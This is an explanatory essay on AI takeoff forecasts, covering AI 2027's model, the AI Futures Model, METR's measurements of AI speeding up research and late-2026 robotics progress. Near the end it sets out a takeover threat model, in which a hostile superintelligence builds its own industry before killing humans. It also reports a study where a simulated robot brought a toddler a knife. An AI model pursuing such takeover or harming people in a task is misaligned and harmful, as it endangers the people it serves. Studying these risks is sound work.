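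For the first stage, AI 2027 gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, or very close to one, which would shorten the calculated gap from ten months to five and a half. The reasons are that people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines, and that a great scientist may differ from a great engineer mainly in what they know.

Otherwise the coder lacks some research skill. The company may only need new training exercises, such as managing a team of coders or predicting the result of an experiment before it runs. If these exercises need no more computing power than the coder's training did (a 25% chance), Kokotajlo and Lifland expect human engineers to take about two years. If the exercises need much more (30%), engineers first have to make training more efficient, which brings the estimate to about five years. Kokotajlo and Lifland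 assign the remaining 30% to a scientific obstacle. For instance, research might require an AI that learns from far fewer examples, and nobody may know how to build one.

AI 2027 also guesses that human researchers would need five years to overcome the scientific obstacle, because the field overcame many similar barriers in the past decade. This guess is easy to dispute. If human researchers needed 20 years instead, the first stage alone would last two years.

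The second leg follows from a rule about diminishing returns, under which each equal step in ability requires total research effort to grow by the same factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that about 10 years of human research, at the 2025 rate, produce an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and that 5 more years produce one as good as its best, so total effort grows by a factor of 1.5. The next step is twice as large, so effort has to grow by 1.5 twice, from 15 years to about 34. The difference is the 19 years in the table.

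The AI 2027 forecast applies the same rule to the third leg, but the step is one and a half times as large as the second because superintelligence is compared with the best people in a whole field, not just one company, and has to be good at every cognitive task as well as AI research.

The result is very sensitive to the five-year figure for the step from median to best researcher. If that step takes ten years, the second leg needs 60 human-only years and the third about 560. The gap grows from ten months to more than two years, even with the first leg unchanged.

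The five-year figure implies that each doubling of total research effort doubles the AI's research productivity about four times. The ten-year version corresponds to about 2.3 doublings. Tom Davidson, whose earlier takeoff model Kokotajlo and Lifland draw on, had a best guess of two in 2022 and later lowered it to 1.2. With 1.2, the same rule and speedups would give a gap of roughly sixty years. Computing power would not stay constant for that long, so this is not a realistic forecast, but it shows how much the one-year result depends on a single assumption about the returns to research.

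Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that Davidson mostly measures how much less computing power new methods need to match old AI systems, and that some improvements would have been out of reach for the old methods with any amount of computing power. They compare the old methods to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years and still not match the best chess programs. Davidson already doubles his estimate to allow for such gains, but they think that is not enough. They may be right, but the chess example is no reason to prefer four to three.

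### Where the speedups come from

The speedup estimates have a little more data behind them. A superhuman coder might make coding about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the overall speedup by multiplying several guesses. Moving computing power quickly to the most important project gives a factor of 1.5 to 3. Running smaller experiments and wasting fewer runs on bugs each give 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments add a little. They then lower the estimate somewhat because copies of one AI may share blind spots. The product is 5.8, and they settle on 5.

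The same method gave 417 for the superhuman researcher, which they rejected because it felt too high. They relied instead on two other estimates, 26 and 24. They acknowledge that the 417 result also casts some doubt on the 5.

The first estimate starts with human researchers who work 30 times as fast but share the same computers. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their work to 60% of its current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for work at leading companies, which depends more on large experiments. They concluded that the fast researchers would make progress about 7 times as fast. Extra copies and higher average ability raise the figure to 26, after a deduction for lack of diversity.

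The other estimate uses a March 2024 survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They estimated speedups of 1.5 to 20 for a similar situation, averaging about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average because the survey asked about all AI progress, not just software. They then multiplied by 2.5 because the AI researchers in their forecast would all be as good as the best human.

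For the jump from 25 to 250, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, or 3.25 times counting only research taste. A superintelligent researcher is twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median, so they squared 3.25 and got about 10.

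That is weak support for one of the most important numbers in the forecast. If the speedup stayed at 25, the remaining 114 human-only years would take about four and a half years, and the whole gap would be about five years. The 2,000 matters much less, because if the speedup never rose above 250, the third leg would take four and a half months instead of two, and the calculated gap would be 13 months.

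Kokotajlo and Lifland also commissioned forecasts from FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Its four forecasters estimated that the first leg would take 0.55 years, with a range from zero to 2.1, compared with 0.3 in the simulation. Three of them estimated one year for the second leg, also compared with 0.3. They thought humans alone would need only 11.5 years for that leg, less than the 19 in the table, so they must have expected a much smaller speedup. Dividing their medians gives a speedup of about 12, while the table's figures imply an average of about 64. On FutureSearch's numbers, the first two legs take roughly a year and a half.

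### Computing power and other bottlenecks

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the software engineer Steve Newman called AI 2027 the best researched argument for short timelines but doubted its speedups. Under Amdahl's law, the slow parts of a process limit how much you gain by speeding up the rest. In the comments, Newman imagined AI research as 200 activities. If AI barely helps with ten of them, and those ten make up 1% of the work, overall progress can be at most 100 times as fast.

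Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the milestones rule this out by definition, because a superhuman AI researcher has to beat people at every task that would otherwise hold up the research. Newman accepted this and withdrew the objection in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, but added that such a broadly capable AI might take longer to build. That would increase the human-only years instead of reducing the speedups, and could lengthen the gap just as much.

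Greenblatt thought a shortage of computing power for experiments was the more serious worry. An AI company can copy its AI researchers but not its chips. AI 2027 includes this limit. In September 2027 of its scenario, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of an AI that is better at research than any human, at about 50 times human thinking speed, but research progress is still only about 50 times as fast.

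Whether the speedup can rise much further depends on research taste, because an AI that chooses better experiments gets more out of the same chips. Greenblatt guessed that a company's best employee is ten times better at using computing power than its median employee. An AI two such tenfold steps above the best employee would then be 100 times better than that employee. He called this extrapolation aggressive but reasonable, since he saw no sign of returns slowing near the top of the human range.

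Kokotajlo and Lifland make a similar argument, citing the very high pay of top researchers. Still, differences among people can't show how far the limit lies above human ability. Lifland said on AXRP that, at least in public, essentially no one had studied how quickly AI improves at research taste.

Newman remained sceptical of very large speedups. In Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, he described how AI might reach a speedup of 2,500, the story's figure for superintelligence. The AI could choose experiments ten times better, learn five times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have ruined half of them and run each with a twenty-fifth of the computing power, which together would give that figure. He thought any one of these would be remarkable. Greenblatt suggested imagining the reverse, an AI company with a few mediocre researchers who think 100 times more slowly. If that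 company would fall far behind, many fast and brilliant researchers should pull far ahead. Newman found this helpful but suspected that improving AI involves other work that nobody has fully listed.

By the calculation above, even a speedup that stopped at 250 would add less than three months. The delay could be longer if another of Newman's objections is right. He points out that a takeoff this fast leaves almost no time to learn from use in the real world. Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, rented a San Francisco car park for idle cars, which then honked at one another through the night, a problem its developers had evidently not foreseen. A superintelligence, which is supposed to be far better than people at tasks such as running a business, might also need practice that no simulation provides.

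This applies mostly to the third leg, in which research ability has to spread to everything else. Lifland answered that long research projects teach general skills, such as planning, and that a fast-learning AI could soon pick up the facts of a new field. He conceded in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that the team had never gotten around to justifying this leg thoroughly.

Newman also argued that complicated projects nearly always take longer than planned. Greenblatt replied that such delays cancel out in the speedup estimates, which compare AI with humans doing the same research, but he agreed that the criticism applies to the estimates of how long humans alone would take. Kokotajlo thought the criticism was reasonable to the extent that the team's forecasts resemble planning.

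### Fixed hardware and fixed speedups

Kokotajlo and Lifland list two things they had no time to model. One is growth in computing power. More chips would allow larger training runs and more experiments, so leaving out this growth makes the forecast too slow. The omission matters most for the long outcomes, because software progress on fixed hardware could almost stall before superintelligence. This possible stall is why the third leg has an upper estimate of a million human-only years, which Kokotajlo and Lifland think is probably too high.

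The simulation also omits uncertainty about the speedups. Every run uses exactly 5, 25, 250 and 2,000, although the survey-based estimate of 26 for the superhuman researcher had a 90% range from 8 to 139. The published range for superintelligence therefore reflects only uncertainty about the human-only years. A reader who is also unsure of the speedups should be less confident in a gap of about a year than the published curve suggests.

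### What titotal's critique changes

In June 2025, a physicist and blogger who writes as titotal published the most detailed critique of AI 2027's numbers. It addressed the timelines model, which forecasts when the superhuman coder will arrive, not the takeoff model. The AI Futures Project admitted "important limitations and a few outright errors" in its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Fixing the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, found moved one version of the median for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029.

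Lifland explained on AXRP that the takeoff method avoids an error in the timelines model. In that model, the team had assumed that if AI doubles researchers' speed, software improves twice as fast from then on. But later discoveries are harder to make, so the same help produces less progress over time. The takeoff method starts from the years humans alone would need for each leg, which already include this growing difficulty, and its speedup compares humans and AI at the same stage.

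So the corrections delay the start of the takeoff by more than two years without lengthening the takeoff itself. titotal's broader complaint that the modelling lacks evidence applies at least as strongly to the takeoff, because nobody has any data on research by superhuman AI, whereas the timelines model could be based on measured trends in what AI can do. The AI Futures Project replies that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer to the takeoff forecast saying that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

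## Later takeoff models and their longer gaps

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the method behind AI 2027's one-year gap with a larger simulation called the AI Futures Model. With Eli Lifland's settings, the gap between an automated coder and superintelligence grew to about five years in the median run. In November 2026, based on evidence from inside Anthropic, the team concluded that AI was speeding up research much earlier than the model had allowed for, and it moved its forecasts most of the way back to 2027.

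### Davidson's 2023 model

The new model is patterned on one that Tom Davidson built in 2023. Davidson divided AI research, including work on chips, into many tasks and estimated how much AI would have to improve to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them.

He measured that distance in effective compute, which combines computing power with the quality of the software. If a new training method needs half as many chips for the same result, effective compute doubles. Suppose full automation takes 1,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the gap is three years, or somewhat less because AI helps with the research. If full automation takes 100,000 times as much, the gap is closer to five years. The estimate depends mostly on the assumed distance, which nobody can measure in advance.

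With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, chips and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and a version with newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The model mainly covers the period before full automation and covers little of the path from there to superintelligence. Davidson didn't claim it was a good guide to what happens after full automation.

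### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The first stage estimates when the automated coder will arrive, which marks the start of the gap. It extends METR's trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete to a length that the forecasters think would be enough. It then adjusts for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's own contribution to research, and for the chance that each doubling of task length comes more easily than the last. With Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031, while one of the AI 2027 team's older calculations had put it in January 2027.

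In the second stage, AI already does all the coding, but people still have better research taste. The stage ends when there is a superhuman AI researcher. How long the stage lasts depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves.

Coding alone can produce only a limited takeoff. Lifland told AXRP that in the model, unlimited coding labour with today's research taste speeds up research only about 15-fold, because the company soon runs short of chips for experiments. Better research taste gets around the shortage by making each experiment more useful.

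The third stage is self-improvement. Human researchers no longer contribute, and AI keeps improving its own software until it approaches the limits of intelligence. In some runs, AI goes from superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, progress stalls until more chips are available. The new model gives lower odds to both very fast and very slow takeoffs than the AI 2027 calculation did, because it includes growth in computing power, which that calculation left out.

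### When improvement speeds itself up

A fast takeoff usually requires a feedback loop in which each improvement takes less time than the last. Whether research taste alone can produce such a loop depends on two quantities.

The first, M, is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) by which research effort grows when software efficiency grows tenfold. Software efficiency is how much ability a company gets from a given amount of computing power. Research effort is roughly the number of experiments the company runs, weighted by how well it chooses them.

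The second, beta, describes how hard the next improvement is. It is the number of orders of magnitude by which cumulative research must grow for software efficiency to rise another tenfold.

Suppose beta is 0.3. Ten to the power 0.3 is about 2, so every tenfold gain in efficiency requires accumulated research to double. Suppose also that a company has done 10 units of research and is adding 10 a year. The table compares an M of 0.6, which quadruples research effort after each tenfold gain, with an M of 0.18, which multiplies it by one and a half. To keep the arithmetic simple, effort changes only at the end of each step.

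| Tenfold gain in efficiency | Research needed | Effort and time if M is 0.6 | Effort and time if M is 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 units | 10 a year, 12 months | 10 a year, 12 months |
| Second | 20 units | 40 a year, 6 months | 15 a year, 16 months |
| Third | 40 units | 160 a year, 3 months | 22.5 a year, 21 months |

When M exceeds beta, effort grows faster than the difficulty of the next gain, and progress accelerates. The times in the third column halve at each step, so in theory an unlimited number of gains would fit into two years, though in reality software would reach some limit first. When M is smaller than beta, each gain takes longer than the last. When the two are equal, each gain takes a year.

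Each doubling of research effort takes 2^(beta/M − 1) times as long as the previous one. A footnote to the December announcement applies this formula with 0.315 for beta and 0.248 for M. With these median values, a tenfold gain in efficiency multiplies research effort by about 1.8, but the next tenfold gain requires accumulated research to grow by a factor of about 2.1. If only taste improves, each doubling of the research speedup therefore takes about 20% longer than the last.

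In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, each doubling was about 30% shorter than the last, which is close to the first case in the table. If the first doubling takes three months, eight doublings, which multiply the speedup by 256, take a little over nine months on AI 2027's assumption and just over four years on the new median.

### Where M and beta come from

Lifland's team estimates beta by starting the simulation in the 2010s and fitting it to the progress that followed. M is harder to estimate. The team splits it into two parts: how much better the best researcher's taste is than the median researcher's, and how quickly AI moves through that human range as it gets more capable.

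The team surveyed people for the first part. For the second, it looked at other fields where AI has already gone from worse than ordinary people to better than the best, and assumed that research taste would follow a similar course. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the slowdown since AI 2027 to this second estimate, so this assumption affects the gap most.

It is also a shaky one, because research taste may not behave like the skills in those comparisons, many of which give a quick and clear score. A poor choice of research direction can take months to show, while a bad move can lose a game within the hour. That would be a reason to expect slower progress in taste. But companies now have a strong incentive to train for it directly.

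The uncertainty is large even within the model. In 38% of the simulations each doubling is faster than the last, and in 17% the acceleration is at least as strong as in AI 2027.

### From simulated odds to Lifland's own

With Lifland's settings, 26% of runs reached superintelligence within a year of the automated coder, and 43% within three years. When takeoff is measured from the stricter superhuman coder instead, the model gives a 38% chance that it is at least as fast as AI 2027's median of about a year.

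Lifland then adjusted these odds by judgement. He raised the chance of a takeoff within one year slightly, to 30%, and the chance of one within three years by more, to 60%. The model leaves out AI's effects on chip design and production and on the wider economy, which he thought could make a real difference after about a year. He also expected a company with an enormous supply of AI researchers to switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

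As with his forecasts for the automated coder, he thought unknown mistakes in the model were more likely to mean slower progress than faster. But he found the arguments for faster progress stronger for takeoff than for the automated coder.

A gap of more than three years is more likely than not under the equations alone, but Lifland judges it less likely than not. On AXRP he gave a median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence, with an 80th percentile of ten years or perhaps a bit more. His median date for superintelligence at the time was probably 2036. His median dates for the automated coder and top-expert-level AI were three years apart, but his median gap between them was about 1.25 years because both distributions have long tails.

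Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment towards faster takeoffs. He called the model the best available but trusted it less on takeoff than on the date of the automated coder. He also questioned why an early start tends to go with a fast takeoff in the model. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% accelerate more strongly than AI 2027 assumed, twice the overall share. Kokotajlo pointed out that a late start could also lead to a very fast takeoff, because companies would have vast numbers of chips by then.

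### Davidson and Houlden's software explosion

Davidson's 2025 model starts at the point where his earlier one was weakest, when AI has fully automated AI research. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, he and Houlden ask how far such an AI could improve software without additional chips.

Their answer depends on three things. The first is how much research speeds up at the moment of full automation. The second is how far software can improve before it reaches the limits of the chips, since progress slows as it gets close to them. The third is r, the returns to software research, which plays the same role as M divided by beta in the AI Futures Model. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, and r is lower if good ideas run out quickly or if many researchers working at once get in one another's way.

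Davidson's best guess for r was about 1.2. The AI Futures Model's median figures correspond to about 0.8, and AI 2027 used values of 1.56 and 2.77 at different points. With an r of 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, and the eight doublings in the earlier example take about 17 months. The gap's length is very sensitive to r in this range. Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 makes progress accelerate instead of slow down, and the evidence isn't good enough to rule out either value.

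The two models measure slightly different things, however. Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement into an equivalent number of extra researchers working in parallel. The AI Futures Project considers research taste a more natural unit. Its simulation also lets computing power grow, whereas Davidson and Houlden deliberately hold it fixed.

Davidson and Houlden's best guess for r implies accelerating progress, but their model gives only about a 20% chance that the explosion would be faster than AI 2027's median, according to a rough calculation in the forum version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. According to the same post, Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software explosion could last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress (only 3.3 doublings), while Davidson and Houlden expect at least several. If Erdil and Barnett are right, the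 explosion could start just as fast but stop well short of superintelligence, and progress through the rest of the gap would then depend on the slower growth of computing power.

### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, some of which matter far more than others. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa, shows that changing one of them can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether each doubling in the length of coding tasks is easier than the last.

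That sensitivity affects the gap's length as well as its start, because in the model early starts go with fast takeoffs. Kwa thought task length was too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value.

His alternative has eight parameters and leaves out task lengths. It assumes that AI automates a growing share of research but never all of it, so the remaining human work limits the pace, as in Amdahl's law. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032.

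This date depends most on beta (the growing difficulty of research) and on how much software has to improve to automate more of the work. Kwa's range for the efficiency gain needed to go from 50% to 73% automation is about 4.5-fold to 67-fold, which suggests that this second parameter was very uncertain.

Kwa's model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so it can't forecast a takeoff from superhuman researchers to superintelligence, but it is still a useful check on the longest gaps. Even without full automation or superhuman taste, most of his runs reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. A gap of several decades would require something outside the model, such as a deliberate slowdown or a long stall in computing power and new methods. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and described its parameters as educated guesses.

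| Model | What it covers | Main result | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | 20% to 100% of AI research tasks | Human-level AI in 2040 with the original settings | Effective compute needed to get from 20% to 100% |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Full automation of AI research onwards, with fixed chips | About a 20% chance of beating AI 2027's median pace | r, the returns to software research |
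| AI Futures Project (December 2025) | Automated coder to superintelligence | 26% within one year, 43% within three | How quickly AI improves at research taste |
| METR (February 2026) | Up to 99% automation of AI research | Median of 2032; no takeoff forecast | Growing difficulty of research, and efficiency gain needed to automate more of it |

### Earlier starts in April, slower retraining in August

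The first revision, in April 2026, moved the forecast dates earlier but barely changed the gap between them. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing faster than they had estimated, and Kokotajlo was impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the task length he required of an automated coder from three years to one. The AI Futures Project's forecast for top-expert-level AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. Minor changes made Kokotajlo's takeoff slightly faster.

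The August revision added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the team preferred, extrapolates the coding speedup, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple version of the speedup method. Kokotajlo estimated a current coding speedup of 2, so the gain from AI (the speedup minus 1) was 1. He expected that gain to double every five months and put the automated coder at a speedup of 20, a gain of 19. Reaching that gain takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

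The inputs are much less certain than this result suggests. Corrected for one unusually strong model, Anthropic's staff surveys implied a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to about November 2027. A METR study that probably underestimated the current speedup gave 1.04 as its lowest figure. Starting from that figure, a five-month doubling time would put the date in spring 2030.

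All three methods gave similar dates. The team found this encouraging but acknowledged that it might have unconsciously chosen inputs that fitted its existing views. Its members still differed on the overall forecast. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was now November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

The August model also made takeoff slower by adding the time needed for retraining. A better training method doesn't produce a smarter AI until the company trains a new one with it. If each round of training took two months, for example, at most six rounds would fit into a year, however quickly the AI produced ideas. The change mainly reduced the chance of very fast takeoffs.

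New preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which was developing a test of research taste, pointed the other way. They suggested that Claude Opus 5 was already level with human experts on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI improves at research taste from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and his estimate of the best researcher's advantage over the median from 3.7 times to 4 times. Halstead used 2.69 and 4.35 for these two estimates, and Kokotajlo kept his at 3 and about 4.

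M should grow in proportion to the first of these figures and to the logarithm of the second. If beta stayed at its December value, each doubling of the speedup would take about 7% longer than the last on Lifland's new figures, but about 8% less time on Halstead's and 11% less on Kokotajlo's. This rough calculation ignores retraining and new chips. Still, the three use the same equations and much the same evidence, yet their estimates differ on whether successive doublings would get slower or faster.

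Halstead set explicit limits to account for missing factors. To allow for AI's help with building chips, he capped each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability for each of the four options. To allow for research steps that no model had listed, he gave each run a one in four chance of a six-month minimum. These limits are guesses, but readers can see and dispute them more easily than an adjustment made by eye.

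### Grading AI 2027's pace

The team also made forecasts without a takeoff model, by comparing events with the AI 2027 scenario and calculating how fast reality was moving relative to it. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to 75% in July, and the August update gave a range of 70 to 90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are averaged.

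A slower pace delays and lengthens the takeoff. At 65% of the pace forecast in AI 2027, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than fitting within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to take even longer, before counting AI's help with research, because growth in computing power and staff would slow. At 75% of the forecast pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

Applying one pace to the whole story is questionable, because the grades come from the years before the takeoff. The averages also mixed measures as different as benchmark scores, revenue and spending on chips. As late as August, the research speedup, which matters most for a takeoff, was far behind most of the other measures and gave the least support for a short gap. It was behind partly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.

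### The November reversal

In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't expect much empirical evidence about takeoff speeds over the following year, but some arrived about eleven months later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to an AI company. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

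Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. That is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because chips also limit progress. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The team estimated that AI's contribution was now five months ahead of the AI 2027 story.

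All the forecasters now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They gave top-expert-level AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If both arrived in 2027, less than a year would separate them.

The team used several methods to reach these dates. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of their speedup gave mid-2028. The team also reran the AI Futures Model. The runs that matched a 1.7-fold effect in November gave a median of February 2027. Requiring the runs to also match a 1.2-fold effect in May moved the date later, because the matching runs grew less steeply.

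The filtered result deserves the least weight of these. It comes from a model that gave the new observation a very low probability, and keeping only a few extreme runs doesn't correct any mistake in the equations they share. The team suspected and looked for such mistakes but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler extrapolations avoid this problem, but they aren't independent of one another because they rely heavily on data from one company and on its employees' impressions.

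METR's figure of 2 is also uncertain. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the right figure is 1.4 and AI is responsible for 80% of it, AI has sped up progress by about 1.3 times, which would have been much less surprising.

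METR mainly measured the current speed. A short takeoff also requires the acceleration to compound, which is again the condition on M and beta. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson's latest toy model, which the November update cites, also gives about a year, but it assumes that a software explosion happens. A 1.7-fold effect is compatible with an M slightly below beta, in which case the later doublings would take longer. Repeated measurements over the coming months would be needed to tell whether the acceleration is compounding.

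Zvi Mowshowitz thought the new forecasts were moving in the right direction but that some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He points out that the past data are noisy and that, with exponential growth, a small error in the rate of acceleration can change the predicted date substantially.

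## Robots and physical production

AI research can speed up a great deal on the chips a company already owns, but a robot workforce must be built in factories. Workers must cast the housings, wind the motors and ship the finished robots, and better ideas shorten only some of these steps. This is the main reason to expect physical production to be the last part of the interval.

It also gives an AI with hostile aims a reason to wait. In the AI 2027 story, Kokotajlo and colleagues have OpenBrain's data centres drawing 2 gigawatts of power by late 2025, on sites scattered across the United States and joined by billions of dollars' worth of fibre cable. People run the power stations, mend the cables and make the replacement chips. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that a superintelligence with bad aims would want its own industrial base quickly, so that it could kill all humans "without the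 lights going out". (A well-meaning one would hurry too, he thinks, because an automated economy could cure cancer sooner.)

The wait for the full set of capabilities depends on both how skilled robots are and how many there are. Skill is mostly software, so once one robot can splice a cable, its maker can copy the program overnight to every other robot of the same build. The number of robots grows only as fast as factories can build them, so after a breakthrough in skill there could still be only a few thousand excellent robots, too few to keep the power grid running without people.

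### What robots could do by November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presented it as the company's most capable model of this kind. The company tested it on the production lines of two Mercedes-Benz plants, at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany, using Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2. The robot had to pick loose metal brackets out of a bulk bin in the order the line needed them and put them in the right containers. Another AI model kept track of the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

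The trial was a proof of concept. Google did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long they took or how fast the line was running, as the Chinese journalist 宋 (2026) noted in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*. The robot's usefulness also depends on what the 96% counts. If it counts single brackets and a car needs ten, only about two thirds of the sets would be complete and correct, and a person would have to check them all. If it counts whole sets, the robot is much closer to being useful. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the model improved markedly after a few weeks of extra training and performed almost as well on the real line. If evidence from outside the company confirms this, it may matter more than the 96%, because a robot that needs only weeks to learn a job could learn a great many jobs.

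Sorting brackets is a narrow job, but DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. It reported that success rates on some of them rose by up to 100%, which means they at most doubled, and some of the earlier rates were low. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists company figures for the previous model on an Apollo robot. That model could unscrew a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screw one in only 36% of the time. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts, used a dustpan successfully in 32%, and picked things up from the floor in about 46%. The light bulb results suggest that taking things apart was easier than putting them together, and repairing a substation requires both.

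General-purpose language models can now control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models steer a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, through ten household and industrial tasks. Each model gets five practice runs per task and may keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. It is then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details, to see whether it has learned the task or only memorised one room. A good result would still only show skill with a simulated robot, whose joints don't wear out as a real robot's do.

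The speed at which robots are improving is more striking than their current level of ability. Playground, which runs a leaderboard for robot-control software, combines several benchmarks into one index. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best system's relative capability rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the whole year before. A ninefold gain in odds means that the newer system would beat the older one roughly nine times out of ten. On five benchmarks that the company has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in three months.

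Playground attributes the acceleration to two general-purpose language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. The acceleration could therefore be partly a one-off, caused by people discovering that the newest language models are good at controlling robots, which they had hardly been used for. If progress continues at its recent speed, Playground expects the best system to complete 90% of the hardest tasks in one of the main tests on real robots by late 2027. Each task would take minutes and cost about $12. Even then, the robot would be expensive to use, at $144 an hour if each task took five minutes.

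Predictions about robots have often been too early. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, collect decades of examples, including a Wall Street analyst who thought in 1983 that the market for personal robots was ten years off, and a South Korean minister who said in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. They think the evidence is better this time. But their own experiments, in which Claude models controlled a simulated robot in everyday situations, show that a model can know what to do and still fail to do it. The models nearly always behaved well in written versions of the same situations. With a simulated body, they often failed to understand what was around them, and one of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so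 these are not everyday error rates.

On this evidence, robots in late 2026 can do some factory jobs under supervision but are nowhere near maintaining a power grid alone. Three months of fast progress is too little to tell whether they are two years away from that or twenty. The wait could be short because robot skill now seems to benefit directly from progress in language models, so it would also improve quickly in the fast takeoffs described by the earlier forecasts. A superintelligence might solve the remaining problems in robot control within weeks, but it would still have hardly any robots to run the software on.

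### How fast factories could build them

The AI 2027 team begins its argument about production with the bomber factory that Ford built at Willow Run, Michigan, during the Second World War. Three years after the American government asked Ford to build it, the plant was producing a bomber an hour. Alexander attributes this to nearly unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories.

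Alexander expects a superintelligence to have all four: funding, factories, talent and government support. Investors would rush to fund it. An AI company could buy the factories, since in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all American car companies except Tesla combined. Talent would not be a constraint. Governments would cooperate for fear of falling behind, which Alexander illustrates with two countries whose economies start at the same size. If full automation produced growth of 50% a year and half-hearted automation produced 25%, the faster-growing economy would be about 70% larger after three years.

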